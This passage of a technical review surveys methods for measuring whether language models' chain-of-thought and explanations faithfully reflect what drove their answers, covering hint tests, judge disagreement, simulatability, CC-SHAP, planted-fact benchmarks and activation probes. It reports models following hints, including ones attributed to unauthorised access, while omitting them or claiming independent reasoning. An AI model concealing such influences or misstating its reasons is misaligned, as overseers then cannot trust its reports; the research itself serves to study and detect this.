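Some of the switches may have been accidental. A model that answers a hard question inconsistently can switch to the hinted option for reasons unrelated to the hint, and its explanation then leaves nothing out by not mentioning the hint. Young's sixth hint allows a rough estimate of how often this happens. It added no text and only reordered the options so that the target came first, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. If accidental switches were equally common with the other hints, they would make up about 9% of the 10,276 cases. But they would make up 29% of the switches after the claim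 about the model's earlier answer, which had the lowest disclosure rate, at 35.5%.

The measured disclosure rate also depends on which text the judge reads. Reasoning models write a chain of thought and then a separate reply for the user. Young searched both texts for keywords and found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) sorts cases by whether the hint appears in both texts, only one or neither. Its figures imply that the hint appeared only in the chain of thought in about 55% of cases and only in the reply in 0.5%. If mentions in the two texts were independent, the hint would appear only in the reply in about 4% of cases.

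Young concludes that models systematically suppress their awareness of the hint when they write the reply. A less dramatic explanation is that a reply usually argues briefly for the answer, and nobody asked the model to list its influences. Either way, a user who sees only the reply will miss most of the mentions of the hint.

### Who decides what counts as a mention

In a second paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The first searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found a disclosure rate of 74.4%. The second also passed every text without a match to a panel of three language models, which raised the rate to 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, was told to decide whether the text gave the hint as a reason for the answer, and its rate was 69.7%.

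| Hint | Cases | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

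The disagreement is clearest for the professor's hint. In 883 cases, the patterns and panel found disclosure and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened twice. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.06.

Young describes a typical disputed text, in which the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis of the chemistry, it also arrives at B. The pattern search counts this as disclosure because the text mentions the professor. Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the chemistry as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible. The looser reading is useful for finding suspicious influences, since the mention shows where to look. The stricter reading is better for judging faithfulness. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so unless the switch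 was accidental, its claim to have reached B independently is false.

The choice of classifier also changes how models and hints compare. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models when the patterns and panel are the classifier (98.9%) and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 is (68.3%). In *Lie to Me*, Young suggests that models acknowledge social pressure less readily than rule-breaking. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts fit this, but with the patterns and panel the professor's hint has the highest disclosure rate of the five.

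The 74.4% figure calls for some caution because Young's pattern-only rates for each type of hint average about 82% when weighted by the number of cases. The other two classifiers don't have this discrepancy, so the 13-point gap between them is more reliable. No human labelled the texts, so the study can show how much the classifiers disagree but not which is most accurate.

The language model that Zaman and Srivastava used as a judge agreed with their own annotations 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it missed most of the real ones. Overall agreement can be high when mentions are rare, because a judge that usually answers "no mention" will usually be right. Even with a perfect judge, reading the text cannot show whether the model used the hint internally, so some researchers train probes to detect hint use from activations.

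### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often fail to mention hints, but they attribute much of this silence to compression, which would make the explanations incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first point out that other tests often disagree with the hint test. When three small open models switched answers after a hint was added, at least 80% of their explanations did not mention the hint. Replacing these explanations with an ellipsis still changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. For the same model, unlearning at least one reasoning step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where that test was possible. These results are compatible with the hint test, because an answer can depend on an explanation that omits the answer's most important cause.

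Their second argument uses a new measure, faithful@k, which is the chance that at least one of k explanations mentions the hint. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted option. If c of these mention the hint, then

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c silent responses) / (ways to choose k from all n)]

With the professor's hint, this reached almost 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With metadata, or with black squares marking the answer, it hardly rose for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava reason that if explanations omit the hint because they are compressed, further samples should eventually mention it, whereas if the explanations are unfaithful, the omission would persist however many samples they drew. They read the rise with the professor's hint as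 evidence that the explanations were incomplete. They also argue that if the models were only occasionally faithful, the curves should have risen similarly for every type of hint.

The arithmetic does not support this conclusion, because faithful@k rises with k whenever any response mentions the hint, whatever the reason the others omit it. If 40 responses switched and only 4 of them mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 10%, but faithful@16 is 0.88. If the disclosure rate is close to zero, the curve stays nearly flat. Different disclosure rates could therefore produce both the steep and the flat curves, and faithful@k cannot distinguish a model that compresses its reasons from one that only occasionally reveals them. Also, someone overseeing a deployed model normally sees one explanation, not the best of sixteen.

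Keeping an explanation short is also a better reason to omit minor factors than to omit the one that changed the answer. Mentioning the professor would take only a clause, and in Anthropic's experiments the explanations that left out the hint were longer than the ones that included it.

The third argument is the mediation evidence, which shows that reasoning can carry part of a hint's effect without ever mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava found that such reasoning often made the other options less likely, as well as making the hinted one more likely. This is good evidence against the claim that all such reasoning is post-hoc. For Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, however, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the reasoning on its own made the hinted answer less likely. In that setting, the hint's effect on the answer had to come by another route.

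Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all chains of thought are faithful. They suggest treating the hint test as a measure of "verbalized sensitivity to a known intervention", which is a fair description of disclosure. A low disclosure rate is strong evidence that readers cannot rely on explanations to reveal this kind of influence, but weaker evidence about whether the reasons they do give are real.

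### When models stop following hints

Hint tests only work on models that follow hints. If a model switches its answer on only 5 of 500 questions, each of those cases moves the disclosure rate by 20 percentage points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the vanishing signal problem and report that frontier models follow such hints less and less often. The open models in Young's replication still switched in 20% to 45% of hinted runs, so the problem does not yet affect every model.

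The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report Anthropic published with that model, included studies of the faithfulness of the model's reasoning. According to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic later wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". This suggests that by September 2025 Anthropic no longer considered the hint test adequate for its newest models, though it did not announce there that it had abandoned such tests for good.

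### Changing ordinary content

An alternative is to change something that even a very capable model should not ignore, because it ought to affect the answer. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) inserted words into the input until the model's answer changed. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it did not mention the inserted words. As in the hint test, they considered only inputs where the answer changed.

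This all-or-nothing rule ignores how much the model's probabilities change. An insertion that lowers an option's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the answer, while one that lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer the same despite its much larger effect. An explanation can also pass by repeating the whole question, since it will then contain every inserted word.

Siegel and colleagues replaced the flip with the size of the shift in the model's probabilities. They measured it as the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all the options:

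shift = ½ × Σ |probability after − probability before|

In the paper's example of the four horses, inserting "joyous" caused a shift of about 0.7. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. Suppose four insertions cause shifts of 0.70, 0.40, 0.10 and 0. If the explanations mention only the first two inserted words, the correlation is 0.91. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.37. Explanations that repeat the whole input gain nothing, because they mention every inserted word, however small the shift it causes.

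Single words are a crude way to represent the reasons for a decision. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) estimated the effects of whole concepts, such as a person's gender or a patient's symptoms. A second language model identifies the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed. The researchers then estimate each concept's effect from the changes in the answers, using a statistical model that pools information across questions so that each question needs fewer rewrites. They compare these effects with how often the explanations present each concept as a reason. This comparison can detect explanations that leave out an influential concept and explanations that cite one with little effect, while the hint test can detect only the omissions.

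The quality of the test depends on the rewrites. When Mayne and colleagues applied this method to records of breast cancer patients, it produced medically inconsistent records. They also point out that changing one concept at a time misses cases where one concept's effect depends on another, such as when a symptom matters only above a certain age.

### Predicting the model's behaviour on related inputs

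Mayne and colleagues avoid having to decide what counts as a mention. They reason that a faithful explanation should tell an observer how the model makes decisions, and so help the observer predict its answers to similar questions. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its verdict. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the verdict and predicts the first model's verdict on a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

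normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

To keep the altered cases realistic, they used pairs of real records that differed in at most two features. The 7,000 pairs came from seven datasets covering subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

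Part of the remaining error came from the models' inconsistency. Even an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78%, compared with 36% for its explanations. Gains also varied by subject, averaging 43% on diabetes and only 6% on moral dilemmas.

A helpful explanation can be unfaithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the random highlights showed. A sensible argument for a verdict might help the predictor even if it had nothing to do with how the model reached that verdict. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped the predictor more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

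The consistent advantage is evidence that models include some information about themselves in their explanations that an outsider lacks. But a model with no access to the original model's internal process could provide almost 90% of the GPT-5 family's gain. Most of the gain therefore reflects how well a good argument for the answer predicts behaviour, and only the small difference is evidence of faithfulness.

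Averages also hide serious failures, since between about 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. In the income task, changes to education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to race, sex or age had little effect, so such explanations were not generally a sign of hidden social bias.

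### A medical audit

All of these tests treat changed answers alike, though in medicine some changes are far more dangerous than others. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) presents an audit designed around clinical content. Like a generic test, it needs no classifier trained on activations, but its edits and part of its scoring make sense only in medicine. Some edits turn "acute" into "chronic", negate a symptom, or change a patient's age or sex. The audit covered 14 models, most of them small open ones, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

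In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the drug that prevents acute mountain sickness and correctly chose acetazolamide. When the experimenters changed "acute" to "chronic", the model's reasoning still discussed acute mountain sickness and the answer stayed the same. Xu and colleagues call this decoupling. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, their figures for edits to severity, negation and demographics imply roughly the following split:

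| | Answer stays the same | Answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning does not mention the new detail | 73% | 17% |
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 8% | 3% |

The 73% is weaker evidence than it appears that the reasoning doesn't affect the answer. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them, so a competent doctor would usually have kept the same answer too. The only remaining evidence is that the explanation doesn't mention the edit, and a faithful explanation need not mention a detail that made no difference. Xu and colleagues argue that it should still acknowledge the change, which is a reasonable requirement for a medical record but goes beyond faithfulness.

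The right-hand column, where the answer did change, is the closest equivalent to the hint test. The new detail appeared in the reasoning in only about 15% of those cases. Even this figure is hard to interpret, because the models changed their answers about as often after edits meant to preserve the content as after edits meant to alter it, so many of the changes may have been accidental.

The audit provides better evidence that the models' answers depend only weakly on their reasoning. Corrupting the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged in most models, and the typical open model did about as well with no reasoning. Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" when it does not drive the answer, and they distinguish this from reasoning that misdescribes how the model reached the answer.

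The clinical scoring was less successful than the clinical edits. It weights most heavily changes from an urgent diagnosis, such as sepsis or stroke, to a harmless one, and recognises urgent diagnoses by keywords. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers, and both judged the change harmful in 10. The keyword score flagged only 2 of the 75, because it missed harmful treatment choices when none of the options named an urgent condition.

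## How well generic tests identify unfaithful explanations

Generic tests often give opposite results for the same model. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of them on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 questions per task. On one task, which asks whether a description supports a claim, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, scored 0% on the truncation, mistake and filler tests and 100% on the paraphrasing and hint tests because it gave the same answer whatever the experimenters changed. An unchanged answer counts as a sign of unfaithfulness in the first three tests and of faithfulness in the other two.

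To find out which tests are accurate, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Parcalabescu and Frank had none, so they could only compare the tests with one another. Later researchers have tried to construct such explanations.

### Self-consistency and CC-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank, who object that output-only tests measure self-consistency, regard it as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares which parts of the input the model draws on when it answers and when it explains. If an explanation is faithful, they argue, each input token should matter about as much to the explanation as to the answer. The calculation has four steps:

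1. Estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer. The measure is the token's Shapley value, φ, which is the average amount by which showing the token raises the answer's probability, taken over many combinations of hidden and visible tokens.
2. Divide each value by the sum of all the absolute values, so that large and small probabilities become comparable.
3. Repeat this for every token of the explanation and average the results.
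4. Compare the two lists with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

In symbols, for input token j,

r_j = φ_j / Σ |φ_i|

c_j = average of r_j over the tokens of the explanation

CC-SHAP = cosine similarity between the r_j for the answer and the c_j for the explanation

Suppose a model has to classify the two-word review "not good". The probability of "negative" is 0.50 with both words hidden, 0.60 with only "not" visible, 0.20 with only "good" visible, and 0.90 with both visible. Showing "not" adds 0.10 when "good" is hidden and 0.70 when it is visible, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.40. Showing "good" subtracts 0.30 when "not" is hidden and adds 0.30 when it is visible, so its value is 0. The ratios for the answer are therefore 1 and 0. If the two words contribute equally to the explanation, its ratios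 are 0.5 and 0.5, and CC-SHAP is 0.71. The example also shows a weakness, since "good" has a value of 0 even though showing it changes the probability by 0.30 in both cases.

CC-SHAP has the practical advantages that it gives a graded score, works for post-hoc explanations as well as chains of thought, and doesn't need anyone to decide whether a text mentions something. It takes about four minutes per example. But the objection still applies to it, as Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge. CC-SHAP hides tokens, which is a kind of edit to the input even though they say it needs none, and it still measures a change in an output probability. It also ignores what the explanation claims. A model could write "I paid no attention to the word 'not'" in an explanation that depends heavily on that word, and the false statement would score well.

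*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) looks further inside the model using activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. Its score, Causal Faithfulness, compares the causes of the explanation with the causes of the answer, which addresses the complaint about looking only at outputs. But a high score means only that the two sets of causes agree. Whether such agreement identifies true explanations still needs to be checked on cases where the true explanation is known.

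### Planting a fact in the model

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edit facts in a model to create cases where the faithful explanation is known. For a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make two versions of the model, one edited to represent her as a researcher and the other as a lawyer. Both versions should answer no, but for different reasons. For the first version, "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation and "Rihanna is a lawyer" is an unfaithful one, so a good test should give the researcher explanation the higher score.

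In another of their four tasks, the model has to say how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The correct answer is two, but a model would also answer two if it mistook the countertop for a fruit and the grape for furniture. The remaining tasks use analogies between cities and countries, and questions that require several facts in sequence.

A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score, with ties counting as half. This resembles AUROC, except that each comparison is between two explanations of the same answer to the same question. Guessing gives 0.5. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edit by stating the new fact in the prompt. They supplied ready-made explanations because the models' own explanations often failed to mention that fact.

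Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The filler test, which replaces the whole explanation with dots, did best overall and was the only one to beat guessing significantly on every task with both models. On fact-checking, it scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.89 for Gemma. These scores come from a graded version of the test, which measures how far the answer's probability falls. When they recorded only whether the answer changed, as the original tests do, the filler test's score on fact-checking fell to 0.50 for Qwen. Across all four tasks, the all-or-nothing versions of the four text edits scored between 0.44 and 0.57 for Qwen, close to guessing.

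The graded filler test may owe its success to something simpler than faithfulness. Its score is

score = P(answer with the explanation) − P(answer with filler)

Suppose the first version of the model answers "no" with probability 0.95 after the researcher explanation, 0.80 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after dots. Subtracting 0.60 gives scores of 0.35 and 0.20, so the test ranks the pair correctly. But because the 0.60 is the same for both explanations, the ranking depends only on which explanation makes the model more confident, and a model that has just read that Rihanna is a researcher will probably be less confident after a sentence that calls her a lawyer. In the original version of the test, the number of dots depends on the length of the explanation, so the filler differs slightly between the two. When Zaman and Srivastava used the same short string of filler for every explanation,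 the test improved on three tasks and stayed about the same on counting, which is consistent with the probability after filler contributing mostly noise.

The method also depends on the edits having worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava compared how predictable each explanation was for the model, assuming that the faithful one should be more predictable. This held for nearly every pair in fact-checking but for fewer than half in analogies, probably because the planted facts contradicted well-known capitals. The labels for analogies are therefore doubtful, and CC-SHAP's scores on chains of thought for that task, 0.32 for Qwen and 0.94 for Gemma, are weak evidence either for or against it. Changing the model's weights instead of its prompt produced better edits for analogies and counting but much worse ones for fact-checking.

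Even in the successful check, picking the explanation that is more likely under the model separates the fact-checking pairs better than any of the faithfulness tests. These pairs are an easy case because the unfaithful explanation contradicts a fact in the prompt. The explanations that worry people in practice are fluent, consistent with the prompt, and written by the model itself.

### Asking experts to label explanations

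For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought, none of them prompted by an edit, from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The questions came from LogiQA, TruthfulQA, AQuA and the biomedical part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps responsible. They first worked independently, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed or were unsure, and discarded those they could not settle.

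Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that people cannot judge faithfulness applies here. Shen and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, but argue that unfaithfulness often leaves visible signs. They sort the unfaithful cases into two groups. In about 42%, which they call post-hoc reasoning, the text seems to justify an answer already chosen. The other 58% or so, which they call spurious reasoning chains, have gaps, contradictions or steps unconnected to the answer. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24%.

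These are signs of a bad argument, but a bad argument can accurately record bad reasoning. If a model jumps to a conclusion and its explanation records the jump, the explanation is faithful, though the annotators would probably mark it down for skipping a step. The labels partly track whether the answer was correct. In the published counts, 52% of explanations for wrong answers were labelled unfaithful, against 23% of those for right answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* re-examines the detectors with this split between right and wrong answers in mind. Agreement between the two annotators was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97, but it was measured on the labels after discussion and shows only that the annotators applied the same criteria.

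Shen and colleagues ran eleven detectors and scored them mainly by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful) and recall R (the share of unfaithful explanations that the detector flags):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Language models acting as judges did best. Averaged over the four models and four sets of questions, a judge that assessed the whole explanation scored 0.62, and one that looked for errors step by step scored 0.55. The five tests that edit the explanation or the options averaged between 0.34 and 0.45, and inserting mistakes scored highest among them. Random guessing scored 0.32.

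Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat on F1. A detector that flags every explanation has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of explanations that are unfaithful. On the algebra problems in AQuA, 26% of Qwen's explanations were unfaithful, so flagging all of them would score 0.41. Inserting mistakes scored higher, at 0.59, but the other four edits scored lower. Truncation and option shuffling each scored 0.29, removing steps 0.23 and paraphrasing 0.21.

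The judges' lead also calls for caution because a judge reads the same words as the annotators and looks for similar signs, so it can match their labels without detecting anything about the model's process. An editing test uses different evidence, and when it disagrees with the annotators, there is no way to tell which is wrong. Shen and colleagues also note that unfaithful explanations from the more advanced models were harder to detect, and suggest that those models write more deceptively plausible explanations. The whole-explanation judge's average F1 fell from 0.74 on Llama to 0.47 on Gemini. But the score for random guessing also fell, from 0.40 to 0.23, as F1 does when unfaithful cases are rarer, so at least part of the judge's drop is not due to deceptive writing.

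### Answers that reveal how the model reached them

A third approach is to choose tasks in which the output reveals the intermediate steps. Suppose a model is asked for the birth year of a novel's author and gives the birth year of a different, identifiable writer. The model probably picked the wrong author, so an explanation that names the right one is probably unfaithful. This test doesn't require editing the model or judging how convincing the explanation is. However, it depends on how reliably the output indicates the intermediate step, since the model might have had the right author in mind and misremembered the year.

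Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built the BonaFide benchmark on this principle. According to the paper's abstract, it contains 3,066 explanations from 10 models on 13 tasks, and the best AUROC was 0.70 for whole explanations and 0.59 for individual steps. A detector with an AUROC of 0.59 is not much use for finding the step where an explanation goes wrong.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes the part of BonaFide that uses misleading hints, and uses 1,016 explanations from it. Each explanation is for an answer that followed a hint to an incorrect option or statement. The hints take six forms, including a user's opinion, metadata and a fake error message. An explanation counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and as unfaithful if it leaves the hint out or credits the answer to an invented source. Only 127 of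 the 1,016 are faithful. A detector that flagged every explanation as unfaithful would therefore have an F1 of 0.93 and an AUROC of 0.50, which is a good reason to prefer AUROC here.

In this part of the benchmark, "faithful" means that the explanation discloses the hint. Truncation instead tests whether the decision depends causally on the explanation, so it may well classify nudged reasoning of the kind Macar and colleagues found as "faithful" when BonaFide would label it "unfaithful".

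### Why the results differ

Only three text edits appear in both *A Causal Lens* and FaithCoT-Bench, and the two studies rank them differently. The table shows their published scores, averaged over all models and tasks.

| Test | Zaman and Srivastava: share of pairs ranked correctly | Shen and colleagues: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filler | 0.73 | not tested |
| Truncation | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.54 | 0.45 |
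| Paraphrasing | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.55 | not tested |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The two columns are on different scales, so only the rankings within them can be compared. Truncation clearly beats inserted mistakes in the first column and trails slightly in the second. It trails there only because of algebra, and on the other three sets of questions it is marginally ahead, at 0.44 to 0.42. Shen and colleagues explain that an edit is informative only if it changes a step that matters to the answer, as most steps in algebra do. In questions about facts, the edit often changes a remark that the answer never depended on.

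The filler test's first-place ranking comes only from Zaman and Srivastava's comparisons between two explanations of the same answer, where the difficulty of the question affects both equally and cancels out. In ordinary use, a detector has only one explanation to score and must apply the same cut-off to easy and hard questions. On an easy question, the model gives the same answer when its explanation is replaced with filler or cut short because it knows the answer anyway, as in Lanham and colleagues' results on school science. This problem remains in FaithCoT-Bench and in any real application. A test could therefore do well at comparing pairs of explanations but poorly at detecting whether a single explanation is unfaithful.

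The form of the explanations also affects the results. Many of the planted-fact explanations are a single sentence, and the original truncation test kept only the first third of the characters, which often left a broken phrase. When Zaman and Srivastava cut the text at more natural points, the gap between Qwen and Gemma narrowed on every task except analogies. Some of the original gap apparently came from differences in how the two models react to broken text.

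Even so, results probably differ between benchmarks mainly because the label "unfaithful" covers different failures, such as naming the wrong planted fact, skipping a step or leaving out a hint. There is no reason to expect one test to detect them all equally well. A high score on one benchmark supports using the test for that kind of failure, on similar models and tasks, but is weak evidence about how well it detects the others.

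### Training a model to pass one test

If the tests all measured the same property, a model that improved on one should improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a procedure called FaithMATE. For each question, they sampled several explanations from a model, scored them with one test, and kept the best and the worst. They then trained the model either to imitate the best explanation or to prefer it to the worst, and evaluated the trained model on the other tests. They used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA and LogiQA.

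The gains carried over to other tests only some of the time. Training on one of the four text edits (truncation, mistakes, paraphrasing or filler) raised the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. If the training had no systematic effect on the other tests, about 36 scores on each dataset would have risen by chance. The comparisons are far from independent because they share models and questions, but scores tended to rise overall.

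Training models on the inserted-mistakes test worsened their paraphrasing scores in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues point out that the paraphrasing test rewards a model for keeping its answer when the wording changes, while the other three tests reward it for changing its answer when the text changes. A model that becomes more responsive to its reasoning in general can also start reacting to harmless rewording.

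Gains transferred more reliably between the text edits and unlearning, the test in which Tutek and colleagues erase a reasoning step from the model's weights. Training on text edits improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on unlearning improved the text-edit and CC-SHAP scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better training target for broad improvement. The average gains across all the tests were small, however, at 0.013 for imitation training and 0.020 for preference training, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

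The tests have something in common, but it may not be faithfulness. Sun and colleagues examined how the explanations changed after training and found that most of the gains shared between text edits came from a better match between reasoning and answer. One of their examples asks for a good strategy for improving health and supplies the fact that rest is good for it. Qwen 2.5 7B chose the spa trip both before and after training. Before training, it wrote that a spa trip might not improve health, while afterward it used the fact about rest to support its choice.

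A better match between explanation and answer is enough to raise several scores at once. An explanation that argues for the answer makes that answer more probable, so truncating the explanation or replacing it with filler causes a larger drop in probability. This would happen even if the model had chosen the spa trip for a different reason. Training also raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, so the models got better at answering the questions as well as explaining their answers. Sun and colleagues say they do not claim to validate any of the tests. They also left out the hint test because its results depend so much on how researchers identify a mention, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of this training makes models disclose more.

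In a last experiment, they merged models by adding together the weight changes from training on two different tests. For Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, combining truncation with filler raised the truncation score from 0.12 to 0.38 and the filler score from 0.15 to 0.38, far more than either kind of training achieved alone. The score for inserted mistakes rose from 0.10 to 0.23, although the training didn't target it. The paraphrasing score, which should be zero, moved from −0.02 to −0.04. The merged model apparently depends more on its text in every respect, including slightly more on the exact wording, and a model could change in this way without describing its reasons any more truthfully.

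## How a task-specific probe is built and what can mislead it

A task-specific probe takes its evidence from the model's activations instead of its outputs. The classifier is usually simple, but it is hard to choose the label and to rule out uninteresting reasons for a high score.

### Choosing the label

In the planet example, a professor's hint led the model to answer Mars, and its reasoning never mentioned the professor. A researcher with a thousand runs like this could label each one in several ways:

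- Final answer: 1 if the model chose the hinted option.
- Hint use: 1 if the model chose the hinted option but answers differently without the hint. This takes a second run.
- Stated reason: 1 if the reasoning gives the professor's opinion as a ground for the answer.

The Mars run would get the labels 1, 1 and 0. Probes using these labels would be trained to detect different things in the same activations, and only the hint-use label concerns what influenced the answer.

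Labels for hint use can be wrong because a model may switch to the hinted answer without using the hint. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B mathematics questions, then repeated the ones each model got wrong, adding a remark from the user that suggested the correct answer. If the model switched to that answer and its reasoning never referred to the remark, the paper labelled the text as hint-induced. The comparison texts came from questions the model had solved unaided. But both models sample their answers, and when the experimenters asked the failed questions again without a hint, 59% of the new answers were right. Many of the "hint-induced" switches might therefore have happened without the hint.

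A label can also group cases that differ in important ways. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied wrong answers by two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A wrong answer can mean that the problem is beyond the model, that another attempt would succeed, or that one step ruined a promising attempt. They distinguished these cases by having the model continue many times from different points in each attempt. They then trained a probe to predict only whether the final answer was right. For the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the attempts ruined by one step, but only 47% of those where another attempt would have succeeded.

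A second probe, trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, tended to reverse the order when applied to the same activations. The first probe scored a ruined attempt above an unlucky one 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The probes also differed in other training details, so the labels may not fully explain the reversal. Either way, a probe's ranking depends on how it was trained as well as on the activations.

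### From activations to a score

The researcher next runs the model on every example and records its activations at a stated layer and token position. In Qwen3-14B, each activation is a list of 5,120 numbers. The position has to match the claim, so a claim about what was decodable before the model began to explain requires activations from before the explanation.

Most probes are logistic regressions. Write h for the activation, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant. The probe's estimate that the label is 1 is

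p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying each number in h by its weight and adding up the results. Training picks the w and b that make

−average of [y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)] + λ × Σ w²

as small as possible over the training examples, where y is the true label. The first part penalises confident wrong predictions. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training data, and λ sets how strongly.

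An even simpler method needs no such fitting. Average the activations with label 1, average those with label 0, and subtract:

d = (mean of h where y = 1) − (mean of h where y = 0)

score = d·h

This is the difference-of-means direction. A higher score means that the activation lies further towards the label-1 average.

The two methods can give different results on the same data. In an invented example with only two numbers per activation, the hint-driven runs have activations (5, 4) and (1, 0), and the others have (4, 4) and (0, 0). The averages are (3, 2) and (2, 2), so d is (1, 0), and the scores are 5 and 1 for the hint-driven runs and 4 and 0 for the others. One of the four pairs is in the wrong order, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A logistic regression can instead use the weights 1 and −1, which separate the groups perfectly, with scores of 1 and 1 for the hint-driven runs and 0 and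 0 for the others. The second number takes the same values in both groups, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but subtracting it cancels noise that it shares with the first.

A probe's weights include components that cancel noise, so they don't generally point along the difference between the two groups it separates. For this reason, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used logistic regression to detect a difference but built their directions for changing the model's behaviour from averages.

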